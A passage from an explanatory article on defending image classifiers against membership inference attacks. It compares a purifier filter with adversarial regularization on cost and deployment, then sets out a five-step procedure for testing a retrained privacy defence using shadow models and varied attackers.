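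The purifier trains quickly but slows down predictions. It added 282 seconds to the time needed to classify 50,000 images, or 5.6 milliseconds per image, and Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the search for stored members accounts for most of this. Each retraining of the purifier takes about 36 hours less than adversarial regularization, a saving that the slower predictions would cancel out after about 23 million images. A defender who expects to retrain often and answer few queries therefore has reason to prefer a filter such as the purifier, while a busy service might prefer a single, longer training run.

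These figures are too low for a purifier that trains against new attacks, because the 2022 version has no auxiliary opponent. Adding one and restarting it from time to time would add to the 1.34 hours.

Replacing a filter is easier than retraining the classifier, because the defender can install a new filter without changing the classifier and can return to the old one if something goes wrong. But a filter protects only against attacks made through the service, and anyone who obtains the classifier's weights can bypass it. Retraining builds the defence into the weights, but it changes the predictions that users rely on, so a hospital, for example, would have to validate the model again.

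### The same lesson from adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples went through a similar cycle. Early defences stopped the attacks that existed at the time, but often failed once attackers adapted to them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* compares this history with privacy research. Training on freshly generated attacks did produce useful defences, though without proof that they resist every attack. The lesson from that field is to test each defence with attacks designed for it, because stopping older attacks is little evidence that it will stop new ones.

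### A test for a retrained defence

The following procedure combines Wu and colleagues' two-step evaluation with the membership inference tests developed by Song and Mittal and by Aerni and colleagues.

1. **Freeze the defence.** Fix the classifier, any filter and all the settings. If the defender changes something after seeing a result, the test starts again.

2. **Build defended shadow models.** Train them on random subsets of the data, and run the complete defence on each, with its own opponents and restarts. With adversarial regularization at 38 hours per model, the 64 models of Aerni and colleagues' test would take about 100 days on the machine that Yang, Wang and colleagues used. A tester without that much computing power can start with Song and Mittal's thresholds, which need a single shadow model.

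3. **Train new attackers of several kinds.** None should reuse an opponent's weights, and some should differ from the opponents in design. The set should include thresholds for each class, a network that reads the whole confidence vector, a likelihood ratio attack and a label-only attack. If an earlier release exists, one attacker should compare the two versions, and if the defender plans to publish the weights, another should use them. Variety matters because a weak kind of attacker can make a leak disappear. In one of Parikh and colleagues' tests, linear classifiers found almost no trace of a patient's sex in the representation, while nonlinear ones recovered it with an AUC of at least 0.83.

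4. **Choose the strongest attacker on the shadow models, then run it on the target.** The test records should be absent from the attacker's training data, and the non-members should also come from outside the defender's reference set. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker did better on tweets that the defence had never seen, so testing only on familiar records can flatter the defence. Choosing the winner in advance also avoids counting luck as leakage. If ten independent attackers guess at random about 1,000 records, the best of them will be right about 52.4% of the time on average.

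5. **Report the strongest attack together with the classifier's accuracy.** The report should give attack accuracy and the share of canaries found at a 0.1% false positive rate, alongside training and test accuracy. It should include the same figures for an undefended classifier that stopped training early at similar test accuracy. Without the accuracy figures, a useless model would look ideal. When Parikh and colleagues tested a model that gave every patient the same output, it passed their privacy test, and its diagnoses were no better than chance.
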